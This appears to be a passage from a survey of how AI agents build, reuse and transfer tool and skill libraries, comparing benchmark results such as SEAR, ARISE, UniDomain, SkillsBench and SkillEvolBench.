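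The researchers grouped each tool with the later versions derived from it. An adapted tool therefore still counts as reused, and there is no need to guess from similar text. They then measured how many of these families the model used again in a later round, and how evenly it spread its calls among them:

| Model | Tool families reused in a later round | Calls that went to the top 10% of reused families |
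|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.7% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8.6% | 83% |

Opus built the broadest toolbox, while GPT-6 Sol relied on a few tools and abandoned most of the others. This suggests that GPT-6 Sol could delete most of its tools and lose little. Concentrated use isn't necessarily bad, though, because a good grasping routine should get more calls than a tool for one odd-shaped object. Counting calls is also a rougher measure of reuse than counting the solutions that use each tool, since a program can call a tool a hundred times in a loop.

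The rounds in the main evaluation were repeated attempts at one task in one scene, so much of this reuse may be an agent improving its own earlier solution. That would not meet the stricter definition of reuse, which requires a second task.

The study's test without history doesn't settle whether the tools helped. Over the last three of six rounds, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 15 of 36 attempts with its full history and in 3 of 36 without any. But removing the history took away earlier feedback and images as well as tools and notes, and withholding the feedback alone cut successes to 5. Astra also generated about 99% of its actions directly and wrote hardly any tools. The reuse counts come from other models, which did not take this test.

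Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, ran the missing controls on a larger scale, with five language models on 330 simulated tasks. Each model worked with a library that grew from task to task, with an empty library for every task, and with three short attempts that shared the same time budget. This splits any gain into two parts:

```
library − best of three  =  (no library − best of three)  +  (library − no library)
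                             one long session               what the library adds
```

On RoboLab, the hardest set of tasks, having a library helped some models and hurt others. Kimi K3 rose from 30.1% without a library to 51.9% with one, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 46.9% to 42.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 60.6% with a library written by Claude Opus 5, so the problem was the contents of its own library. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) describes a similar way to isolate a library's value, by freezing it and giving it to a plain agent without the original system's planner, retries or memory of failures.

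The SEAR logs show that skills were reused across tasks. In the first half of RoboLab, three runs of Opus 5 made 660 imports of 202 different skills. Sixty-six later programs included one of these skills, which pinches the rim of a bowl too wide for the gripper.

The logs also contain a harmful item that a use count alone would have ranked among the library's best. In one run, Opus 5 wrote a program to check whether the robot had placed an object correctly, and tested it on 16 attempts. The program later reported success 699 times and was wrong 637 times (91%). Each reported success ended the attempt, so in those 637 cases the robot did not try another grasp. The run scored 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs without the program scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

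## How far learned libraries transfer

The checking program that Opus 5 wrote did its damage on tasks very much like the ones it came from. A library can also fail because something has changed since the agent built it. Some changes are much larger than others, as the library from the yellow-door room shows:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects and goals | a red key, or a room of a different shape |
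| Environment | another game, where a crowbar opens crates |
| Model | a different language model uses the stored entries |
| Domain | packing a warehouse, or editing a spreadsheet |

Unlike the other changes, changing the model can leave the tasks the same. It still belongs in the list because a new model may misuse a library entry that worked well for the old one.

Learned predicates transfer well to new objects and goals, as tests of Silver and colleagues' planner and pix2pred showed. Results are more mixed when more things change at once. Dai and colleagues' Curator solved just under half of its held-out levels, even though these followed the same rules as the training levels. TheoryCoder-2's operators saved many tokens only on levels hard to solve without them.

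### Giving a library to another model

Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, tested whether one language model can use a library that another has learned. Their system, ARISE, stores reasoning procedures written in ordinary language. For murder mysteries, one entry looks roughly like this:

```
investigate_motive_and_intent(narrative, focus)
    For the person named in focus, weigh each possible motive and
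    whether the act was planned. Quote the passages that support this.
```

The agent sees only each entry's name, arguments and a short description. When it calls an entry, a separate model call receives the full instructions and the story, but none of the agent's earlier reasoning. That call returns its answer as text.

ARISE builds a library by having an agent try about 75 training problems of one type and keeping the runs that reach the right answer. A language model then labels each step with a short name, such as "verify alibi consistency", and merges labels that mean the same thing. For each of the most common labels, the model writes an entry based on five examples. A library has at most five entries.

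Lei and colleagues gave the libraries that Gemini 2.5 Flash had learned to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite without changing them. They compared the result with a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and calling tools, running on the same model:

| Task | ReAct agent | With transferred library | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 64.3% | 79.0% | 14.7 |
| Where a character thinks an object is | 49.4% | 61.6% | 12.3 |
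| Assigning people to jobs | 59.0% | 69.7% | 10.7 |
| Basketball contract rules | 33.8% | 66.7% | 32.8 |
| Planning meetings | 32.7% | 45.0% | 12.3 |

The gains are unlikely to be due to chance, since none of the five 95% confidence intervals includes zero. But the ReAct agent is the only baseline reported on the new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and it may be a weak one. In the main experiments, which used DeepSeek-V3, ReAct averaged 38.8%, chain of thought (a single call in which the model reasons to an answer) averaged 49.6%, and ARISE reached 67.4%. More than a third of ARISE's gain over ReAct there only closed the gap between ReAct and chain of thought.

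Making separate calls may also help, regardless of what the library contains. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, replacing the entries with tools that had no instructions and names like `helper_1` lowered average accuracy from 78.4% to 64.2%, so the contents mattered overall. On the basketball rules, though, the empty tools scored 68.2% and the real library 71.2%. The largest transfer gain thus came on a task where the learned text made little difference to the original model. Running the empty tools on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would show how much of the 32.8 points came from the library's contents.

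The comparison also lacks a library that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the new model, learned for itself. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, learning separately, produced entries with similar purposes, such as tracking which movements of an object a character could have seen. If Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would have written much the same entries, the transfer let it skip the learning step but added nothing it could not have worked out.

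### Skill files that help one model and hurt another

Skill files, the written procedures that an agent loads into its context, transfer less reliably. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, gave the same two files about editing spreadsheets to six models. GPT-5.4-mini had written both, one from recorded attempts by GPT-5.4 and the other from attempts by the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The file based on GPT-5.4's attempts helped every model, by between 1.8 and 9.5 points. The file based on Qwen3.5-9B's attempts hurt some of them, including GPT-5.4, which lost 2.0 points.

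*SkillGen* (2026) describes 120 tests in which one model used a file made for another model. The file did no harm in 70% of the tests and raised success by more than 5 points in 42%. The 70% may be too high, because the researchers counted files the system had rejected as having no effect.

A file that works well for a strong model can make a weaker one perform worse. In *Skill Transfer* (2026), a strong agent's file lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success on spreadsheet tasks from 48.0% to 39.5%. This is probably because the file leaves out steps that the strong agent takes anyway but the weaker agent doesn't know to take. The paper's method adapts the file to the weaker agent by comparing the two agents' attempts. On the same benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini solved 15.5% of tasks with no file, 25.5% with the original and 48.5% with the adapted one.

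The direction of transfer is also hard to predict from the models' capabilities. Of the five models that wrote spreadsheet files for Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was the best at the tasks themselves but wrote the least useful files, while the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the most useful ones. In the SkillGen tests, Qwen-2.5-7B wrote the best files for one set of household tasks. For anyone buying or sharing a library, it therefore makes sense to test it with the model that will use it.

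### One planning domain from thousands of videos

For predicates and operators, the widest test so far is UniDomain, the library that Ye and colleagues extracted from 12,393 robot videos. Each video shows a person-guided robot doing one thing, such as taking a lid off a pot. The program turns it into a small PDDL domain:

1. It picks out key frames by adding up the squared brightness of all the pixels in each frame and keeping the frames where this total peaks or bottoms out.
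2. A vision-language model looks at each pair of consecutive key frames and writes an operator for what happened between them. A language model then revises the whole domain.
3. A language model writes five test problems, seeing only the predicates so that it can't tailor the problems to faulty operators. A planner has to solve at least three.
4. Another language model checks the plan for the hardest solved problem for steps that make no physical sense, such as stacking an object on itself.

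If a domain fails either check, the program revises it and tries again, up to five times, and otherwise discards it.

The small domains use different names for the same things, so a planner can't simply combine them. For a given family of tasks, UniDomain selects the relevant domains and repeatedly merges them in pairs until one domain remains. At each merge, a language model decides which similar-looking predicates and operators mean the same thing.

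A merged operator keeps the preconditions and effects of both originals, which can make it too strict. Suppose one `pick-up` was learned from a key on the floor and another from a key on a shelf. If each lists the key's location as a precondition, the merged operator requires the key to be in both places, so the planner can never use it. The checks on the small domains would not catch this because they run before the merging.

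Ye and colleagues tested UniDomain on 100 tasks with blocks, desks and kitchens, none of which appeared in the videos. A single domain merged from 40 videos, with 78 predicates and 61 operators, covered all of these tasks. UniDomain succeeded on 85% of them and found the shortest possible plan on 83%. Code-as-Policies, in which a language model writes the plan as a program, succeeded on 51%. Both methods used GPT-4.1.

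Most of this result comes from the merging. When the planner used only the single most similar small domain for each task, success fell to 19%. When a language model merged all the domains at once, the merged domain had too many errors for the planner to use. The 100 tasks therefore often needed operators combined from several videos, which is the kind of transfer a library is meant to provide.

The researchers scored only the plans. A person controlled the robot by hand to carry them out, and the planner assumed that everything relevant was visible. The researchers also chose the 40 videos to suit the test tasks. The remaining videos served as a pool to choose from, so the test shows that a broad library can be cut down to fit a new family of tasks, but not that one fixed set of predicates works everywhere.

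### Moving predicates to an unrelated domain

All of UniDomain's test tasks involve a robot handling objects on tables and counters, as the videos do. Kitchens and desks contain different objects, but `holding` and `on` mean the same in both. None of the predicate learners covered so far reused its predicates in an unrelated domain, such as going from a kitchen to a computer network.

Some predicates would probably transfer to a new domain better than others. `Holding` could be useful wherever an agent carries things, but its classifier might depend on detecting a gripper, so the agent would need a new classifier even if it kept the operator. `IsEraser` would be useless in a domain without erasers. To test transfer, researchers could freeze a library learned in one domain and compare its performance in another with that of an empty library and that of a language model that writes its own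 predicates. The comparison with the language model matters because such a model can supply `Holding` from its training, which could be mistaken for transfer.

Benchmarks for skill files also don't test whether a library transfers between kinds of work. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) clears the agent's library before the agent moves from one kind of work to the next, so nothing carries over. ARISE, from a different group, likewise uses a separate library for each type of problem.

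### Files written by people and by agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how useful skill files, which describe procedures, were when written by agents and by people. It used 87 tasks in eight fields, including science, finance and office work. The human-written files each covered a class of problems, and many existed before the benchmark. Reviewers rejected any that gave away an answer, and automatic tests checked each result.

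The researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and files. Human-written files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics and software engineering, at 9.7 and 11.6. Models have probably already learned more of the standard procedures in those two fields from training data.

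For three of the combinations, an agent also wrote its own files. One session read the task and wrote the files without solving it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those files.

| Harness and model | No files | Agent's own files | Human-written files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

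*SoK* (2026), a survey of skill files, reports a milder result from an earlier version of the benchmark, in which the agents' own files lowered success by 1.3 points on average.

To find out what went wrong, Li and colleagues read through a dozen attempts. In one, an agent had written that a 3D scan was measured in millimetres and built the conversion into a script. In the next session, the agent ran the script without checking it and got a mass a thousand times off. The researchers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well, which weakens this example. In the clearest success, an agent's file beat the human one because it listed every element the test would check. The file was specific to that task, so it could not have helped with another.

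The most common problem was that agents didn't read their files. In the Codex and Gemini runs, 10 of the 12 attempts the researchers examined never mentioned them. That can explain why the files didn't help, but an agent that ignores its files should do about as well as one that has none, and the scores were 11 points lower than with no files. Part of that drop remains unexplained. The researchers chose the attempts for their extreme results, so they may not be typical.

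### Writing files after trying the tasks

In SkillsBench, the agent writes its files before trying anything, so it can only write down what it already knows or guesses. The obvious remedy is to let it try first. Huang and colleagues had six models attempt tasks from five benchmarks, then had five models write a file from the records of each model's attempts. The model that had made the attempts used the file on other tasks from the same benchmark.

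The files raised success in 75% of the 150 combinations and lowered it in 25%. The average gain over the whole table was only about 2.3 points. Files written entirely from failed attempts were consistently the worst, probably because a list of mistakes doesn't include what works.

Some of the apparent harm may be due to chance. Harm was most common in a set of simulated household tasks, where 14 of 30 files lowered success. Scores on those tasks move in steps of about a quarter of a point, which implies about 400 attempts per score. Chance alone could easily shift the difference between two scores by up to 3.5 points, and all 14 losses were smaller than that. Some of the small gains may also be due to chance.

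SkillEvolBench also tests whether the files help with harder tasks. Its 180 tasks form 30 families, each built around one procedure. An agent works through three tasks in a family and updates its files using a record of each attempt and detailed test results. The library is then frozen, and the agent attempts three more. One hides the need for the procedure inside a broader request, another has a tempting shortcut that fails the full tests, and the last requires combining the procedure with others.

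Without files, the ten models solved an average of 34.7% of these later tasks. The table shows how much each kind of stored experience changed that:

| What the agent had | Change on later tasks (points) |
|---|---|
| Condensed records of its earlier attempts | +2.9 |
| Its own files, revised after failures | −2.6 |
| Its own files, revised after every attempt | +0.4 |
| Human-written files, never revised | −2.4 |
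| Human-written files, revised after every attempt | +0.8 |

These changes are all small, since a single extra task moves one model's score by 1.1 points. Even so, they give no evidence that turning experience into files helps with harder tasks, and the plain records did best. But when the agents repeated the original three tasks, the files they had revised after failures raised success by 4.0 points on average, so what they had learned mostly applied to tasks they had already seen.

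The human-written files did badly here because the researchers deliberately covered only the basic version of each procedure and left out what the harder tasks would need. This result therefore doesn't contradict the 16.6-point gain in SkillsBench, where people had tried to write good files.

Lei and colleagues conclude that agents lose useful detail when they condense an attempt into a general procedure. When the researchers required every update to add a script or reference document, the libraries grew, but success on the later tasks generally did not improve.

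### Why the results disagree

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, seem to contradict SkillsBench directly. They also had agents write files in one pass, without trying the task first. Success rose from 10.2% without files to an average of 30.4%, and human-written files reached 74.5%. Most of their tasks even came from SkillsBench. The designs differ in ways that explain much of the gap:

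| Study | When the agent writes | Tasks in the test | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | before any attempt | the same task | −8.1 to −11.5 |
| SkillLearnBench, one pass | before any attempt | variations of one task | +20.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | after a batch of attempts | other tasks in the benchmark | +2.3 |
| SkillEvolBench | after each attempt, with revisions after failures | harder tasks in the family | −2.6 |

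Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent usually failed without a file and could solve with a human-written one. An agent with a 10% success rate without a file has a lot of room to improve and little to lose from a bad file. In SkillsBench, the three agents had success rates between 36% and 47% without a file, so a bad file could make them fail tasks they would otherwise have solved.

Agents don't always use the skill files available to them. In SkillLearnBench, the agent used 71% of the files written in one pass. In most of the SkillsBench attempts that researchers examined with Codex and Gemini, the agent ignored the files. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) shows that human-written files have the same problem. Success dropped substantially when agents had to decide for themselves whether to load the right files, and again when irrelevant files were also available.

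In ARISE, Lei and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's average accuracy fell from 77.7% to 66.1% when it read the library's text as documents instead of running it as procedures in separate calls. That was slightly lower than the ReAct agent's accuracy with no library, so the same content can help or hurt depending on how the agent receives it.

Zhong and colleagues also let agents revise their files over four rounds. Agents that relied on their own judgement improved briefly and then got worse. Agents that could question a "teacher" model with access to the human-written files kept improving. We would expect this if an agent can't find the gaps in its knowledge by rereading its own work. But the test covered one kind of task and one model, and in the main experiment, files written with the teacher's help had no higher average success than files written in one pass.

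In SkillLearnBench, the test tasks use the same procedure as the task the agents wrote their skill file for, but with different data or wording. The agents did about as well on these as on the original task. SkillEvolBench changes what the agent has to do with the procedure, and the gains disappeared.

Some of the most positive results come from *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), which describes a system that writes, tests and manages its own files. When a different agent, Hermes, used these files, its success rate rose from 37.2% to 51.9%, compared with 48.0% when it used human-written ones. This is good evidence that files can transfer between agents. However, Hermes seems to have used the files on the same 47 tasks that they came from, so the result provides little evidence about new tasks. The researchers counted the other 28 tasks in the set as failures.

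CoEvoSkills also improves files through testing, developing a set of checks alongside them. It was evaluated on a different selection of SkillsBench tasks. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compares three papers that used the benchmark and finds that they used 85, 86 and 87 tasks, some with changed instructions. SkillsBench scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Results also vary with the model, and none of these studies tested the current generation. The newest models in SkillsBench were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

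### Catching harmful entries

Even good files sometimes lower an agent's score. In SkillsBench, human-written files did so on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. The researchers found that these files often prescribed a correct but complicated method where a simple one would have worked, or a tool that the agent couldn't fix when it broke. They suggest that each file should state when not to use it and give a simpler alternative.

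Harmful files are hard to identify by reading them. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of files and asked which would work better. It was right 46.4% of the time, no better than guessing. When the true difference was at least five points, it was right only 15.8% of the time. The better files tended to describe specific failures and how to avoid them, while the worse ones gave general advice that read well.

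GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 73.8% when the researchers told it to look for specific failures, concrete instructions and lists of risky actions. This figure is probably too high, because they worked out these criteria from the same kind of comparison and tested them on the same 151 pairs. A second test is more convincing. When they gave the criteria to the models that write the files, the new files did better than the old ones in all nine combinations tested, by 1.55 points on average.

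The surest check is to run the agent on new tasks with and without the entry. For success rates near 50%, a rough rule for the number of tasks needed on each side to detect a difference *d* is

```
n ≈ 2 / d²
```

Detecting a gain of 16.6 points, the average for human-written files in SkillsBench, takes about 73 tasks. Detecting a gain of 2.3 points, the average that Huang and colleagues found for model-written files, takes about 3,800. Running the same tasks with and without the file reduces these numbers, but a team with a few dozen test tasks can still detect only large effects, such as a file that lowers an agent's score by 20 points rather than two.
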